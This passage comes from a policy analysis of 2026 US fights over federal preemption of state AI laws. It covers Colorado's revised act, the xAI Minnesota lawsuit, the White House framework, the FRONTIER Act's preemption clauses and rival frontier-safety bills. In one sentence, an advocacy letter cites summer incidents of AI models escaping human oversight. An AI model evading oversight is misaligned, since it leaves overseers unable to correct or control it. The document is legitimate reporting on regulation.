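No court reached that point. On May 14, 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, a narrower replacement focused on notices to consumers. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements."

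The administration got much of what it wanted from Colorado without a court judgment, but it is hard to say how much the lawsuits contributed. Polis, a Democrat, had criticized the 2024 act even though he signed it, and he had supported federal preemption partly to get rid of it. The legislature had already delayed the act. The suits may have sped up the change, but Colorado's leaders were unusually open to it.

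The new law did not end the pressure either. The FTC's own summary of its July proposal, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), refers to Colorado's "recently revised" act, although the summary of Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) calls the state's regulations "already repealed". According to Inside Privacy, the FTC objects that AI companies could still be liable for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use the systems.

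### A second case in Minnesota

In August 2026 the Justice Department entered another xAI lawsuit, over a Minnesota law that bars websites, apps and software from letting people use AI to "nudify" or sexually alter images. The law carries penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI says a company can be liable even if it didn't know about or intend the result. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment and says its own policies already forbid making such images of real people without consent.

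According to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026), the department argued that Minnesota's law reaches further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It did not take a side on whether the judge should block the law. Judge Donovan Frank heard the case on August 19 and said he would rule soon. In late November, Broadband Breakfast was still asking whether the task force or the FTC's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a statute.

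The filing is a small step legally, but it bears on the White House's promise to leave protective laws alone. The department criticized a ban on making fake nude images of people, even though the ban is easy to describe as consumer protection and protects children, among others.

### States kept legislating

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that by June 2026, state legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. Republicans sponsored some of them. Many of the bills dealt with chatbots that talk to children, employers' use of AI, or what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

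Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a frontier AI bill that included outside audits. Its sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat: "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that the bill was law by October. On December 1, a technology trade group still described state regulation as expanding, with interest from both parties (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*).

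In the same story, the Associated Press reported that the White House had given no indication that it had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld money from a state. The claim about court action was too broad, since the Justice Department had already challenged Colorado's act, but the claim about money seems to have been right.

Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the order was designed to have a chilling effect. Bill counts can't show whether it did, because they leave out bills that legislators decided not to write and provisions they quietly dropped. Legislators did move from broad bills to more targeted ones, but the Associated Press attributed that to governors who had vetoed or derailed the broad ones as too hard on the industry. The clearest sign of direct pressure is an April Axios report that the White House intervened in Republican-led states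 to change AI bills it disliked. The White House did this through phone calls to legislators, which could work without a list, a lawsuit or a broadband rule.

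## What a federal standard would contain: the proposals of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative proposal that Trump had requested in his December order. It was his administration's first substantial answer to what a federal standard would require and who would enforce it. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a four-page list of recommendations with no legal force. But it does ask Congress to legislate, which the Action Plan did not, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out. (CSET is a policy research center at Georgetown University.)

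### What the White House asked for

The White House wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", a phrase it did not define. It said more specifically that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. It also said states should not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when someone else breaks the law with their models.

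States could still enforce generally applicable laws against AI companies, including laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. They could also use zoning to decide where data centers go and set rules for their own use of AI, for example in policing and schools.

Some laws fit both descriptions. For example, Minnesota could defend its ban on "nudify" tools as child protection, while a developer could argue that it penalizes developers for what users do. The framework also relies on the phrase "generally applicable", which left laws written specifically for chatbots exposed to preemption in the failed Blackburn-Cruz compromise.

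Most of the new federal duties concern children. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check ages in a "commercially reasonable" way, such as asking a parent to attest, and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would also protect households from higher electricity bills caused by data centers, strengthen enforcement against AI scams, and consider a federal protection against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. The White House had apparently learned from 2025, when worries about children and musicians helped defeat the moratorium.

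The framework contains almost no requirements for the companies building the most capable models. It recommends that national security agencies understand these models and consult their developers. But no developer would have to test a model, publish a safety plan or report an accident, and Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Because states would be barred from regulating development, that part of the standard would be a moratorium without an end date. EPIC criticized the framework as light on protection, which seems right about frontier safety but less fair to the provisions on children.

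Supporters cared more about uniformity. R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* presents the recommendations as a continuation of Trump's call for "one commonsense federal standard" and his aim of outcompeting China. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA, which represents technology companies, expects preemption to improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Nearly all of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

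The framework is the fullest statement of Trump's position in 2026. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom was still quoting Trump's November 2025 post that June, when he argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that overriding state laws would take a deal between the parties, even with the whole federal government involved.

### The House draft and the FRONTIER Act

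Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill preempting state AI laws. Arnold and Bullock write that he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. She said the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, had motivated her. In early June, they and two more members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

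The bipartisan draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. States could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

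Unlike the White House, Obernolte and Trahan proposed substantial federal duties for developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists rules on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside verification. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, says the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the Illinois law would survive, but the sponsor's account is probably more reliable. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

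On July 23, 2026, a year to the day after Trump's speech, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. They had developed it as part of the larger June package, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). The act turned the draft's rules for frontier models into a separate bill and left out subjects such as workforce training. Its preemption clause covered fewer subjects than the June version but had no expiry date.

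The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) puts the heaviest duties on the biggest companies:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
- If the company also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, it would have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it had done so.
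- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would also need a licensed outside body to assess whether its safety measures were good enough, with a report at least every six months.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A new under secretary would write the detailed rules, which seems to conflict with the White House's request for no new rulemaking body.

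Section 9(b), the preemption clause, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, and incident reporting. States could still pass generally applicable laws, regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. California's training-data law would probably survive, since most of the disclosures it requires are unrelated to catastrophic risk.

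The bill does not define "new." If it means new since the federal law passed, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which is already in force. If it means anything beyond what federal law requires, California could no longer enforce much of SB 53. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, which favors the second reading. But a judge would start from the text of the law, which does not include the summary.

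Even under a strict reading of section 9(b), companies could still face the multistate lawsuits that Trump had complained about. Under the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney general who signed up to receive the federal reports could sue a developer for breaking the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A federal lawsuit would block or pause state suits over the same violations. Without one, as many as 50 states could enforce the single set of rules on these subjects.

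By early September the bill was still in the two committees that received it in July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). House committees approved eleven other AI measures or parts of the same effort that summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### One audit rule under four kinds of preemption

If a state required outside audits of frontier models and Congress then passed a law requiring only a published safety plan, the kind of preemption Congress chose would determine whether the state could still enforce its audit rule.

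| Kind of preemption | The state's audit rule | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | The state cannot enforce it for a set period | Publish the plan, and face audits again when the period ends |
| Ceiling | It falls for as long as the federal law lasts | Publish the plan |
| Section 9(b) | It falls, because audits are one of the three listed areas | Publish the plan, and obey state rules outside those areas |
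| Floor | It stands | Publish the plan and undergo the audit |

The House's 2025 moratorium would have suspended the audit rule without requiring even a safety plan.

A ceiling and section 9(b) have the same effect on the audit rule, but their effects on other rules can differ. If the state also protects employees who report dangers at AI companies, a ceiling covering all frontier safety law could remove that protection. Section 9(b) would leave it in place, because whistleblowing is not on the list.

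The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the federal law in this example because it requires a yearly audit. A large developer would face a federal audit instead of a state one. But a company that trained a frontier model and spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years would not need a federal audit, and section 9(b) would stop a state from requiring its own.

### Trahan changes the ceiling to a floor

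On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaces section 9(b) with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not released the full text.

She did this about two weeks after Democrats won the House, but the elections may not be the main reason. Roll Call noted that she had faced significant pushback over preemption before the June draft came out. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter to Senate leaders. They cited that summer's incidents of AI models escaping human oversight and asked for a strong federal floor. They wrote that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal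 standards".

Under a federal floor, judges will usually decide whether a state law is "more protective", unless Congress gives the job to an agency. They will do so when a company or the Justice Department challenges a state law, or when a company resists a state's attempt to enforce one. The audit example is easy, because an audit plus a plan protects people more than a plan alone. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours instead of 72 but cover fewer kinds of incident. It might require audits every two years by stricter auditors, where federal law requires yearly audits by less strict ones. A court could compare each rule separately or weigh the two laws as a whole, and the results could differ.

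Congress could avoid much of this by letting any state rule stand unless a company cannot obey both it and the federal law. That would be simpler to apply, but it would give states even more room to differ.

Trump would not get "only One Rulebook" in either case, because a developer that sells one model nationwide would still have to build it for the strictest state. A floor would mainly affect states with no frontier safety law, where residents would gain federal protections.

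That is a bad deal for the industry, which would take on federal duties while remaining subject to state ones. CCIA had already been fighting state bills one at a time. In May it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. Developers might still get some relief in practice if states decided that a good federal law made their own unnecessary.

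### The rival bills

Two more proposals followed within weeks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised bill. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and his coauthors call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

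Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get federal approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Trahan's proposal is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

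In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026), the bill would override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one before Congress. In 2025, Anthropic had opposed blocking state laws if the federal government failed to act, so supporting some preemption as part of a federal law was not necessarily a reversal.

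Meanwhile, the administration was building federal control over new models without a statute. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let developers voluntarily give the government access to top models before release, and in October a Lawfare analysis called the result a de facto licensing system. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. These measures were closer to the "central source of approval" Trump had wanted than anything in the March framework, but they did not displace any state laws.

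Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would limit that approach. It would make the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### What a Democratic House changes

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. All bills that the current Congress has not passed will expire, including the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan or someone else will have to reintroduce. Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. Guthrie, a Republican who favors preemption, will no longer chair the committee where the moratorium began.

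Republicans will also lose the option they tried first, because from January they can't pass a budget reconciliation bill in the House on their votes alone. They could still try to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but that would need Democratic votes too. Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the preemption fight mentions no attempt to use the 2026 defense bill.

The new majority can stop a ceiling much more easily than enact a floor. A floor would still have to pass the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. Companies that want preemption will probably have to offer Democrats something in return, and Broadband Breakfast suggests audits, incident reporting or whistleblower protections. The original FRONTIER Act already included audits and incident reporting, and its Democratic sponsor still gave up on the ceiling.
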